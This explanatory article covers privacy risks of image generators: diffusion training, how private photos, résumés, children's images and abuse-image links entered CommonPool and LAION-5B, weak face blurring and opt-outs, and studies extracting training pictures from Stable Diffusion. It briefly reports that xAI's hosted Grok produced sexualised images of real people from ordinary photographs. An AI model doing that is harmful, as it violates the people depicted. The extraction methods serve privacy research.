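# Privacy risks of image generation models: personal photographs in training data, sexual images and likenesses of real people

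## Why are image generators a privacy problem?

An image generation model is a program that learns from captioned pictures and then produces a new picture from a text request, a supplied picture, or both. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Imagen are well-known examples. Developers train these programs on millions or billions of pictures, mostly from the web, many of which show private people who never agreed to this use. The trained model can produce a realistic picture of a particular person in a scene that never took place, and some users ask for sexual scenes.

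Personal photographs therefore matter both as training data and as the subject of generated images, but the two are less closely connected than they look. A model trained on a woman's photograph may retain almost nothing of it, and a stranger may use another model to make a fake nude of her even if that model never trained on a picture of her.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Diffusion models are the best-documented kind of image generation model. They treat a picture as a list of numbers, one for the intensity of each colour at each pixel, so a 1,024 × 1,024 colour picture takes about 3.1 million numbers. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which also covers diffusion, divides the method into a fixed process that ruins pictures and a learned process that restores them.

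The ruining is simple. A computer adds a little random noise to a picture, then a little more, for perhaps 1,000 steps, until only something like television static remains. If $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ the noise, the picture after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. The formula lets the computer jump straight to any step without working through the earlier ones, which makes training on huge collections affordable.

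The restoring falls to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. One round of training goes like this:

1. The computer takes a picture and its caption from the training set.
2. It picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in that much noise.
3. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$.
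4. The computer measures the squared error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$, and shifts the weights slightly so as to reduce it.

Training a network to predict noise can teach it what a face looks like, because separating noise from a picture requires some information about what the picture is likely to show. When there is little noise, the network can work out most of the answer from the pixels, but when there is a lot, it has to rely almost entirely on the caption. Its predictions then improve if its weights reflect what usually appears in pictures with those words.

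A separate program, the text encoder, converts the caption into lists of numbers for the network. The network then uses a mechanism called cross-attention to match features of the emerging picture to parts of the caption. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains that this makes the result sensitive to each token (a word or piece of a word) and its context. Personal names are also made of tokens, so if many captions pair one name with one face, training can tie the two together.

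To make a new picture, the computer starts from fresh static and gives the network the user's request in place of a caption. The network guesses the noise, the computer removes a small part of it, and the cycle repeats. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as the refinement of coarse structures into fine details. The same request with different static gives a different picture. Most systems also run the network twice at each step, once with the request and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference:

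$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{request}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}), \quad s > 1$$

This makes the picture match the request more closely but makes the results somewhat less varied. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, which saves a great deal of computing. The same method can also edit a picture that the user supplies.

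Researchers have obtained near-copies of some training pictures from finished image generators, even though these models consist of weights rather than a folder of photographs. Developers sometimes offer this difference as reassurance, and for most pictures it probably is.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and fine-tuning

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse a request, inspect the resulting picture, keep records and close the user's account. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter on their own computer, where no provider checks the requests or results. Users can usually remove any filter the developer included, and the developer cannot recall copies that people already have.

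A provider that hosts an image generator can check how it is used, but must choose to do so. The clearest recent failure involved a hosted system, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) recounts how users found that Grok would make sexualised images of real people from ordinary photographs online.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of new pictures, using the same noise-guessing loop. The weights already encode how faces, fabric and daylight generally look, so the new pictures only have to supply what is particular to their subject or style. A hobbyist might fine-tune a model on thirty watercolours to imitate the painter's style, and someone else might use photographs of an ex-partner. Many people fine-tune with LoRA adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without replacing the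 whole model and are easy to share. A model that could not draw a particular person when it was released may therefore be able to do so a week later, after fine-tuning by someone the developer has never heard of.

### One holiday photograph, three positions

Suppose a fictional woman, Ilse Varrow, spends a week at a lake. Her brother photographs her on a jetty and posts the picture on his travel blog with her full name in the caption. Perhaps thirty relatives and friends read the blog.

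A few years later a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, reaches the blog. The maker of a training set extracts the link and the caption, a developer downloads the picture, and a model is trained on Ilse's photograph. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a web-scraped training set called CommonPool, calls a person in Ilse's position the "data subject" and one in her brother's the "data uploader". It notes that a data subject may not have known of the upload or agreed to it. Ilse also has no dealings with the people who later collect and use the picture.

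At this point, there is some chance, usually small, that the model will reproduce her photograph. Strangers have also used it for a purpose nobody asked her about, which some people will mind more than others. A third harm falls mostly on other people. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024), which examined photographs of Australian children in LAION-5B, a training set of 5.85 billion pictures and captions, argues that their presence helps models produce realistic imagery of Australian children in general. Each photograph adds almost nothing to that ability, which comes from many photographs together.

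Next, a user types "Ilse Varrow" into the model and asks for a portrait. The name alone would be enough to get a recognisable face for a film star, but almost certainly not for Ilse. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, tested four diffusion models on the names of 1,269 public figures. They found that the models tend to draw famous people recognisably and, for people they do not recognise, to invent a plausible face based on the sex or origin the name suggests. For the least famous tenth of the list, outputs for real names could be told apart from outputs for made-up names only about as well as by chance. Even those people had Wikipedia entries, which Ilse does not. Her single captioned photograph very likely had too little effect on the model for her name to produce her face, although an unusual name that appears beside the same face on many pages could have enough.

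Then a colleague of hers finds the blog, saves the picture and uploads it to an image tool with a request to remove her clothes. The model doesn't need to have trained on her photograph or learned her name. It takes her face from the picture and generates the rest from what it learned about bodies in general, so a photograph taken that morning would work equally well. The same thing happened to the people in the Grok case, and it could happen to anyone who appears in a single clear picture.

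Remedies often address only one of these situations. Deleting Ilse's photograph from the training set before the next model is trained would meet her objection to the training, but the colleague could still generate images from an uploaded picture. Blocking requests that contain names would protect the film star but would not stop the colleague, who never typed a name. Checking the uploaded picture or the result would stop him, but only a hosted provider can enforce such a check; the publisher of an open-weight model cannot. Even a perfect output filter would leave Ilse's picture in the training set without her consent.

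### Can a picture on the open web still be private?

An obvious objection is that her brother put the photograph on a public website. *The Great Scrape*, a law review article by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, calls public availability the most common defence of scraping (the automated copying of data from websites). It finds this defence in statements by OpenAI and by Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from more than three billion scraped images.

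The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has given the best-known account of what the retort leaves out. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, was trying to explain what could be wrong with watching people in public places, which theories based on secrecy and private spaces handled badly. She argued that information comes with the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, lists what has to be specified about a flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions on which the information passes from sender to recipient. Her example is a patient who accepts that a doctor will share medical information with a specialist, but who would be appalled if the doctor sold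 it to a marketing company.

Ilse's photograph fits this scheme. The sender was her brother and the recipients were people who know her, on the understanding that they would look at it, perhaps say something kind, and move on. Training uses the same picture but changes the recipient and the conditions. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) notes that people who agree to the use of a photograph in one setting may neither expect nor approve of its use in another. Under the theory, an unfamiliar flow is suspect but can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values, well enough, and a developer could argue that training does.

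A second idea, practical obscurity, is that much information about people is public but known to hardly anyone, because finding it takes effort. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this idea in 1989 in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, a case about a request for the FBI's compiled criminal record on a man named Charles Medico. The requesters argued that he had almost no privacy interest left because the events in the record had already been public. The court rejected this as a "cramped notion of personal privacy" and saw a vast difference between papers scattered over courthouses and police stations across the country and one computerised summary. It was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act and said that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy was a separate matter, so the case is no precedent for Ilse's photograph. Its reasoning about compilation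 still applies quite well.

Human Rights Watch found real cases like the jetty picture. Many of the photographs it reviewed in LAION-5B originally had few viewers and did not seem to turn up in an online search. One was a close-up of two boys from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted", which keeps it out of the site's search results. LAION, the German nonprofit that manages the collection, confirmed that it contained the photographs and promised to remove them. It also urged Human Rights Watch to encourage the children or their guardians to take the pictures off the public web, which leaves that work to the families.

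*The Mythical Right to Obscurity* (Anderson, 2012) makes a principled case for the opposing view, though it predates image generators. It defends the old legal rule that there is no privacy in what happens in public. Anderson's leading example is a bystander's video of a Seattle police officer punching a teenager in June 2010. Thirty years earlier, a few witnesses would have told the story and others would have doubted it. Instead, a cheap camera, YouTube and a search engine turned it into a national argument about race and police use of force. Anderson thinks that defenders of obscurity, who want to restrain these technologies, overstate the harm of exposure and understate its benefits, and that the law should favor exposure in all but a few special cases.

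Anderson's argument is a good one for police videos, but it applies poorly to training sets. She uses "exposure" to mean lawfully gathering truthful information that a person shared in public and making it available to others. When a developer trains on Ilse's photograph, the public learns nothing about her, so the benefits of exposure that Anderson counts do not arise. The developer has to argue instead that the model is useful. Anderson's argument applies even less to the colleague's fake nude, because the image is false. The principle that people give up their claim to a picture by publishing it does not cover Ilse's photograph, because she did not publish it.

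Solove and Hartzog criticise the defence that scraped data is "public", because the word has several meanings. It can mean that many people know a thing, or that an authority has designated it as open to all. It can also mean merely "not private", in which case the defence is circular. They also argue that people ordinarily rely on obscurity, as when they take the rubbish out in their pyjamas because they are unlikely to be seen. They want the law to ask whether a given act of scraping serves the public interest, rather than ban a practice that search engines, journalists and researchers depend on. Under that test, the training of image generators would have to be argued case by case.

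Contextual integrity is less certain to help Ilse in such an argument than its popularity among academics suggests. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, predicts that if courts adopted it, even neutral judges would tend to side with companies. The test begins with a familiar setting that resembles the new one. A developer's lawyers would propose the search engine, which copies everybody's pages and which nearly everybody welcomes. Ilse's lawyer would propose a stranger copying the family album. Much then depends on which comparison the judge finds more natural, and companies go to court more often and have more money to spend on making theirs seem so. Diamantis proposes no replacement and concedes that every other available theory of privacy may be worse.

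## How do private photographs get into training sets, and why does cleaning miss them?

A training set begins like a search index, with a crawler copying web pages. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened to the copies next for one collection, DataComp CommonPool, so outsiders can follow a photograph through each step. CommonPool contains 12.8 billion pictures with captions and was the largest public collection of its kind at the time. The researchers built it for a competition in which entrants choose a subset and use it to train CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a picture and a text match.

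Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial image generator has trained on CommonPool. CommonPool is still relevant because it draws on the same source as LAION-5B, which developers of several well-known generators used, and because auditors can inspect it.

### From a blog to a list of links

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, copies the blog where Ilse Varrow's brother posted her jetty picture. The CommonPool team works from Common Crawl's files from 2014 to November 2022, not from the blog itself, and collects the address of every picture that has alt text. Alt text is the description a page attaches to a picture so that software can read it aloud to blind visitors, and CommonPool uses it as the caption. If the brother's blogging software put "Ilse Varrow at the lake" in that field, the dataset now links her name to a picture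 of her face.

Gadre and colleagues give the size of the pool after each step:

| Step | Picture-and-caption pairs |
|---|---|
| Distinct pairs of address and alt text in the archive | about 88 billion |
| Pairs the team tried to download | about 40 billion |
| Successful downloads | about 16.8 billion |
| Left after the filter for sexual and abusive content | about 13.6 billion |
| Left after removal of near-copies of test pictures | about 13.1 billion |
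| Random selection for release | 12.8 billion |

Two of these steps don't protect someone like Ilse, although they sound as if they might. The content filter scores captions for obscenity, insults and threats, and uses a separate program to look for sexually explicit pictures. It discarded about 19% of the downloads. It doesn't check for private information, so a photograph of a woman on a jetty or of a passport passes.

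The team also removed duplicates for reasons unrelated to privacy. It first dropped repeated pairs of web address and text without looking at the pictures, so one photograph posted at two addresses could stay in the pool twice. Later it removed pictures that closely matched those in the competition's tests, so that no model could score well by having seen the answers in training. The team did not remove repeated personal photographs, although models are most likely to reproduce pictures that are repeated in their training data.

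The only step the team took specifically for privacy was to run a face detector over the pool and record the location of each face it found.

The team then released a table. Each row holds a picture's address, its caption and some metadata, including the positions of the detected faces and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). The pictures stay where they were, so every user who wants them has to crawl the web again, using a script that blurs the recorded faces unless the user turns that off. By early 2025, according to Hong and colleagues, people had downloaded the DataComp collections more than 2.2 million times, half a million of them in October 2024. The team intended the pool for academic research and said that it did not condone its use for deployed models, but it chose a licence that permits commercial use.

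LAION-5B had appeared a year earlier and was the model for much of this. It also came from Common Crawl, and CommonPool's makers acknowledge that the two overlap heavily. LAION (2023) points out that its collections, too, contain only links to images, not the images themselves. The main difference is that LAION computed a CLIP score for each image-caption pair and discarded pairs whose caption fitted the picture poorly.

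Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, found that 16% of the pictures scored within 0.01 of the cut-off. If LAION had set the cut-off 0.01 higher, it would have removed 937,489,831 pairs. Whether a photograph like Ilse's is included could depend on a tiny difference in how well "at the lake" matches a picture of a lake. Knowing Machines also found that pictures containing text that the caption repeats tend to score highest. This probably favours some pictures that a privacy filter should catch, such as a scanned invitation whose caption repeats the names printed on it.

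The companies behind Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, so audits of LAION bear directly on these generators. CommonPool is better evidence about how such datasets are built.

### An audit of one picture in a thousand

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest official version of CommonPool, using the default settings. It is a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the full 12.8 billion. This was still too many to check by hand, so they used software to find pictures likely to contain personal information. One program extracted the text visible inside pictures, and another, Microsoft's Presidio, flagged anything in that text or the captions that looked like a name, an address or an identity number. Simple keyword searches found more. The researchers then looked at the flagged pictures themselves and counted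 only those that actually showed what they were looking for. This manual check was essential because Presidio tends to mistake random strings of digits for bank account numbers.

Scaling such a count up is easy. If a random 0.1% of a collection contains $k$ pictures of some kind, the best estimate for the whole is

$$N \approx 1{,}000\,k$$

Another random sample would have given a slightly different count. For rare things the typical difference is about $\sqrt{k}$, so the estimate is uncertain by about

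$$\pm\,1{,}000\sqrt{k}$$

The team counted résumés more carefully than any other kind of document. The keyword search returned 3,770 entries, and 3,634 still had a working link. Removing templates, illegible scans and obvious fakes left 805. The researchers then looked for a real person with the name on each résumé, usually on LinkedIn, and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a middle name, an employer or a university. That left 168. With $k = 168$ the estimate is 168,000, and the typical error is 13,000, because the square root of 168 is about 13. The team used a margin about two and a half times as wide because it was making several estimates at once and wanted all of them to hold. This gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, and the figure usually quoted, "at least 136,000", is the lower end.

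The true number of résumés is probably well above the range, because the 168 are only those whose owners the researchers could find online, and the search was mostly limited to English. The 805 plausible résumés would scale to about 805,000, though some may be samples that nobody recognised as fake.

By the same formula, if a sample of this size contains no examples of a type of document, the whole collection could still hold up to about 3,000 of them, because a sample this size would miss all 3,000 about one time in twenty.

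The 168 résumés mostly list a telephone number, an email address, schooling and a postal address. Some give a date of birth, religion, marital status, disability or criminal record, and a few include a passport or driving licence number. They also contain referees' contact details and, in one case, the dates of birth of the writer's children. Most came from sites that host or copy pictures, and 20 appeared on more than one such site. The owner of a résumé may well have wanted employers to see it, but probably did not choose to have Pinterest or Bing's image servers keep a copy.

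Hong and colleagues also confirmed that CommonPool contains images of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. They do not estimate how many of these the full dataset contains. One social security number appeared in a military document that a social media account under the same name had posted. CommonPool took the image from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the copy that the crawler found.

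Children appear in the data in several ways. The team found birth certificates, a passport, and a photograph of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Pictures like these often came from news articles or blogs, and the parents may have agreed to that use. The team also checked websites that had joined certification schemes under COPPA, the US law on collecting data from children under 13. These sites supplied 315 entries in the sample, and 14 of them showed a child's face. The rest were mostly harmless. The result mainly reflects how the pool was built, since the crawler treats children's websites the same as any others.

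Image files can also hold personal information in Exif tags, hidden notes written by the camera or phone that can include the time, the owner's name and the coordinates of the place. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag. The audit team re-read the tags of 5,000 of these and found exact latitude and longitude in 28.6%. That comes to about 29,000 pictures in the sample, or some 29 million in the full pool, counting only those whose links still work. About 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also had a full name in their tags.

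CommonPool's download script reads the tags from every file and stores them beside the picture, so someone could search the collection for names and places without ever using an image generator. The risk comes from the collection itself, since coordinates are of little use to a generator and developers do not normally train on them. Anyone who holds the data could also do harm with most of the identity documents, whether or not a model ever reproduces them.

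### Faces that the blurring tool misses

Gadre and colleagues chose SCRFD, a free and fast face detector. They tested it by hand on 3,293 pictures from the pool and reported a recall of 90.53%, meaning that it caught every clearly visible face in 90.53% of the pictures with faces.

Out of 1,000 such pictures, the detector fully covers about 905 and misses at least one face in about 95. A recall above 90% is good for many purposes, but out of a billion pictures it would leave about 95 million with at least one face exposed. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, reached 93.75% on the same pictures, which would leave more than 60 million in a billion.

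Judging from the published test figures, about 16% of the tested pictures showed a face. If the rest of CommonPool is similar, it has about 2 billion pictures with faces, and SCRFD would leave a face uncovered in roughly 190 million of them.

Hong and colleagues measured the failure more directly and more narrowly. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 random pictures and set aside the 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD detected none. They checked these by hand and found 854 with real human faces, 357 with drawings or cartoons, and 234 with no face at all. Each sampled picture represents 128,000 in the pool, so the 854 represent about 109 million, and the team gives a range of 100 to 119 million. This is a minimum because it leaves out pictures where SCRFD detected one face but missed another, and faces that Rekognition also missed.

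Most of the missed faces are small, under 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. Many would be hard to recognise, and a model probably learns little from any one of them. Part of the cause is likely that the team shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before running the detector, to save computing. A face 40 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture is then only about 17 pixels wide. The missed faces also tended to be darker in the picture and, according to Rekognition's unreliable age estimates, younger. The auditors judged that 48 of the 854 pictures clearly showed a child under 13, which scales to around 6 million unblurred pictures of young children in the full pool. Many of the 854 were sharp, high-quality portraits.

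Better face detection would not fully protect people, because blurring a face leaves the caption and the rest of the picture unchanged. Hong and colleagues found 142 entries in which the text gave a person's full name along with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Of the 139 that showed a face, the detector had marked only 119. But even a successful blur would have done little to protect a high school student whom the caption names at a queer event. Someone who knows the student might also recognise them by hair, clothes or companions.

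Developers can switch face blurring off with one setting, and those building image generators have more reason to do so than those building models that only label pictures. Gadre and colleagues trained matching models with and without blurring and found little difference. In one comparison, blurring reduced accuracy on a standard object recognition test from 28.7% to 28.2%. They added that it might do more damage in "generative settings", especially when a model has to draw faces. An image generator trained on blurred faces would probably draw blurred faces. The table also lists the position of every detected face, so anyone who wants to extract the faces can use it to find them.

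### Scans, invitations and children in LAION

The audits of LAION looked for particular kinds of picture instead of sampling at random. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched for pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION collection of 400 million pairs. Expectant parents often share these scans, and the hospital's machine may print a name and a date on them. The researchers collected a separate set of 9,900 pictures, half of them ultrasounds, trained a classifier on part of it and ran the classifier over all of LAION-400M. It returned 1,364 pictures, of which 833 remained after the researchers removed repeats and checked the rest by hand.

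The largest group among the 833 pictures shows women or couples holding a scan. A minority are traditional black-and-white films with hospital details, and others show ultrasound machines or stock models. Another 67 are baby shower invitations, which typically include names, an address, a date and a telephone number. Software that read the text in the pictures flagged 677 pieces of private information. It found at least one piece in 191 pictures, more than one kind in 86, and all four kinds the team looked for (name, place, date and telephone number) in 18.

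These totals should be read with caution. When the team checked its software against 200 hand-labelled pictures, only 62% of the items it flagged as names were correct, and it found only 35% of the names present. At those rates, its count of 228 names would include about 141 real ones, out of some 400 in all. This is a rough extrapolation, but the count is clearly too low. A developer who used the same kind of tool to strip names from a training set would miss about two in three of them.

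Hong and colleagues describe another medical case, in which a person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of LAION's makers replied that the website hosting the files was responsible, since the makers "are not hosting any of these images". This is literally true, because LAION-5B is a list of links, but it leaves the patient to find every website that has a copy while the list still links to them.

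Human Rights Watch found 190 photographs of Australian children in LAION-5B. One shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch (2024) also reported 170 photographs of Brazilian children, including one of a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the data in the file give both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital. Relatives, schools and family photographers had uploaded many of the pictures, some a decade before LAION-5B existed.

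Human Rights Watch says that it reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the collection. Unlike the résumé findings, its findings can't be scaled up to estimate how common photographs of children are in the collection. Nothing suggests that the organisation picked entries at random, and a search for such photographs naturally turns up many. The findings do show that the collection contains these photographs and what information accompanies them.

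Human Rights Watch's follow-up, *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), raised the count to 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children and confirmed that LAION had removed the photographs the organisation had identified. LAION, however, says only some of the 399 reported links contained private information, and that it removed every match as a precaution. The removal depended on Human Rights Watch staff finding the children one by one.

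To remove pictures of children from a training set at scale, software would first have to recognise children. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), a benchmark with 1,675 pictures of children, is meant to improve this detection, partly so that developers can exclude such pictures before training. The paper acknowledges that a good detector would also help someone who wanted to collect pictures of children, but argues that the benefit is larger because such people can already sort pictures by hand.

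### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel mostly checked for matches against child protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. Some of these hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still match after someone has resized or slightly altered the picture. Thiel also searched for pictures similar to the known ones and used classifiers to suggest new candidates for outside organisations to verify. The researchers did not look at the images themselves.

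404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), Thiel had examined about 32 million entries, roughly half of one per cent of the dataset, and the Stanford researchers considered the confirmed number "a significant undercount". The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the images came from many places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. Fortune (2023) noted that the search covered only LAION, so other public collections may contain such images too.

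LAION had filtered for child sexual abuse images before releasing LAION-5B. When Thiel found some in the collection, LAION withdrew it at once and spent eight months cleaning it. The result, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion image-caption pairs (LAION, 2024). LAION did not inspect any pictures. It compared hashes it had computed for its entries in 2023, for a different purpose, with some 16 million hashes from two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with further hashes from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 already confirmed. It also removed tens of millions of entries that its software rated as very likely sexual and whose captions contained suspicious words, and it offered a stricter version without most sexual content.

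LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that the true number must be lower because many of the links are probably dead. However, the figure covers only files that were already on a list. LAION checked every entry, which Thiel did not, but its method could not count images that no organisation had yet discovered. It also matched ordinary hashes, which change completely if a single byte of the file changes, so it would miss a resized copy of a listed picture unless Thiel's list included that copy. LAION concludes that filters alone are "not reliable enough" and that anyone collecting pictures from the web should also check them against the expert lists.

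LAION complained that Stanford told the press about its report before telling LAION, which learned of it from Bloomberg one day before publication. Earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner. But the larger difficulty, as the Stanford Internet Observatory points out, is that no central authority holds the pictures. LAION could take down its list and urge users to delete their copies. It also published the cleaned list so that holders of the old one can compare the two and delete whatever is missing from the new one, but doing so is voluntary. Models already trained on the old collection keep whatever they learned from it.

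### Why opt-outs came too late

Hugging Face, the website that distributes CommonPool's table, works with a service called Spawning that lets people search the collection for their own pictures and ask for their removal. LAION once ran a similar search page, which is now offline. To use such a tool, a person has to know that the collection exists and suspect that their pictures are in it. Removal affects only later copies of the table, and people had downloaded it more than two million times by early 2025. People can also misuse these tools to search for someone else's face.

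Her brother, as owner of the website, can also use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to leave parts of the site alone. Crawlers can ignore the file, though Common Crawl honours it. Many sites changed their files from 2023 onwards to keep out crawlers that gather material for AI, but by then CommonPool's makers had finished gathering addresses from Common Crawl archives covering 2014 to 2022. Changing the file now does not affect those archives.

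The script that downloads the pictures has to visit each site again, so robots.txt could still block it then, but Hong and colleagues found that the script does not read robots.txt. It obeys only a separate marker that the site sends with each picture. A website owner who has already refused crawlers through robots.txt has little reason to suspect that a second refusal is needed. About 51,000 links in the sample did fail because of this marker.

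Deleting the photograph from the blog works better than any opt-out, at least for the future. In April 2025, 21.4% of the sample's links no longer worked, although all of them had worked when the makers built the pool two years earlier. Most often the page was gone, and in 19% of the failures the server refused access. One site accounts for about 0.4% of the sample, or some 50 million entries in the full pool. All its pictures had become unavailable, and the site now shows a login page. Because the pool stores only links, people have some control over pictures like these after the fact. But the caption, with Ilse's name in it, stays in the table, and anyone who downloaded the picture earlier still has it. If another website copied the photograph, the table may list that address as well.

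Keeping most of these pictures out of CommonPool and LAION-5B would have required the people concerned to object before image generators of this kind existed.

### Uploads and undisclosed training sets

Users can also send photographs to developers directly. When someone asks a hosted image tool to retouch a portrait, the provider receives the portrait, and its terms of service determine whether it may train on it. These terms vary by company and account type, and companies revise them often. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on submissions from personal ChatGPT accounts, including pictures, unless the user opted out. The rules excluded submissions from business customers and developers unless they opted in. A provider that may train on a picture has not necessarily done so.

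When the colleague uploads Ilse's jetty picture, the colleague, rather than Ilse, controls the account setting for training. Ilse is not a party to the terms and would have no reason to look for a setting. Deleting the blog post does not remove this copy, and no search tool for public collections will show it.

Public auditors cannot examine uploads or most commercial training sets. The makers of CommonPool describe many of the leading collections as proprietary, including the 400 million image-text pairs on which OpenAI trained its original CLIP model. Human Rights Watch could find the photographs of Australian and Brazilian children only because LAION's list was open to anyone. LAION argues in its defence that openness let Thiel find the abuse links and let others correct the collection. Organisations that publish their data receive nearly all the criticism, which is somewhat unfair. Hong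 and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could make developers more secretive, though they note that companies had already become so.

If a developer gathered a closed collection from the open web, some personal photographs and documents are almost certainly in it. They got into CommonPool because of the size of the collection and the limits of software, and a company faces both problems. The proportion may differ, however. A company may buy better detectors, license some of its pictures from agencies, match against lists of abuse images, or remove nearly all faces. It may also have kept faces on purpose because it sells a product that draws people. An audit of CommonPool does not show which of these a company has done, so the figures of 100 million unblurred pictures and 136,000 résumés cannot simply be applied to the training set of a current commercial generator. Even the developers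 who disclosed using LAION-5B did so only for particular models, which does not reveal what their later models trained on.

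## Can a model give back a photograph it was trained on?

It can, but researchers have shown this for only a tiny share of the pictures in any very large training set. The best-known study recovered about a hundred pictures from Stable Diffusion, most of which appeared at least a hundred times in its training set. Models trained on small sets reproduce a much larger share. Ilse Varrow's jetty picture, which is on one blog, is fairly safe if a developer trains on it along with billions of others, but much less safe if someone fine-tunes a model on it and nine other pictures.

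### What counts as a copy

A generated picture almost never matches a training picture in every pixel, so researchers have to choose how close is close enough. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ as

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values in each picture and every value lies between 0 and 1. They count a training picture as extracted if some method that does not start from the picture itself gets the model to output a version within a distance $\delta$ of it. For Stable Diffusion they set $\delta$ at 0.15.

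Saving a picture again as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 away from the original. One of the team's copies, a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, was 0.031 away from the original photograph. At the limit of 0.15, colour values are typically off by about 15% of the full range, so a copy would be visibly different from the original.

Any fixed threshold will miss some cases and wrongly flag others. When the team asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable face, but every training picture was more than 0.3 away, so the result does not count as a copy. Drawing a known face in new pictures is a separate ability called identity memorization. On CIFAR-10, a research collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, nearly all the images flagged at a strict threshold of 0.05 were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another anyway.

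For CIFAR-10, the team therefore checked whether an output was unusually close to one training picture compared with its 50 nearest. One output, a blue sky, was 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but many other blue skies were about as close, so it was not a copy. Another output was a copy, since it was 0.07 from its nearest training picture and almost all the others were more than 0.2 away.

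Later studies mostly use SSCD, a program built to detect copied images, which scores the similarity of two pictures on a scale up to 1. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024) count a score above 0.7 as a successful extraction by a strict standard and a score above 0.6 as one by a loose standard. Some studies use much lower thresholds, so "memorized" may not mean the same thing in two papers.

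### A hundred pictures from 175 million attempts

Nasr and colleagues expected models to copy mostly the pictures that occur many times in the training set. They searched the 160 million pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 for near-duplicates and selected the 350,000 most repeated. They then generated 500 pictures with each one's caption as the prompt, 175 million in all.

A model normally produces a different picture each time it starts from new random static. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated for a caption were nearly identical, the team took this as a sign of memorization and compared the result with the training set. Their formula for measuring similarity rated unrelated pictures as alike when they had plain grey backgrounds, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged a pair of pictures by the tiles that differed most.

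"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 94 copies within the distance threshold of 0.15, and 109 when near-copies recognised by eye are included. The larger count is about one copy for every 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to produce copies. A recognisable person is the main subject of 58% of the copies. Most of the others show products for sale, logos or posters.

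Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training set. The team acknowledges that this is partly because it searched among repeated pictures. It also tested the 10,000 pictures that least resembled anything else in the set, since models sometimes memorize unusual examples, and recovered none. This is good evidence that copying is rare, but 10,000 is a small sample. If 3 in every 10,000 pictures were extractable, a test of this size would still find none about one time in twenty, and the whole training set would contain 48,000 extractable pictures. The true rate for ordinary pictures is probably lower, because the team tested unusual ones.

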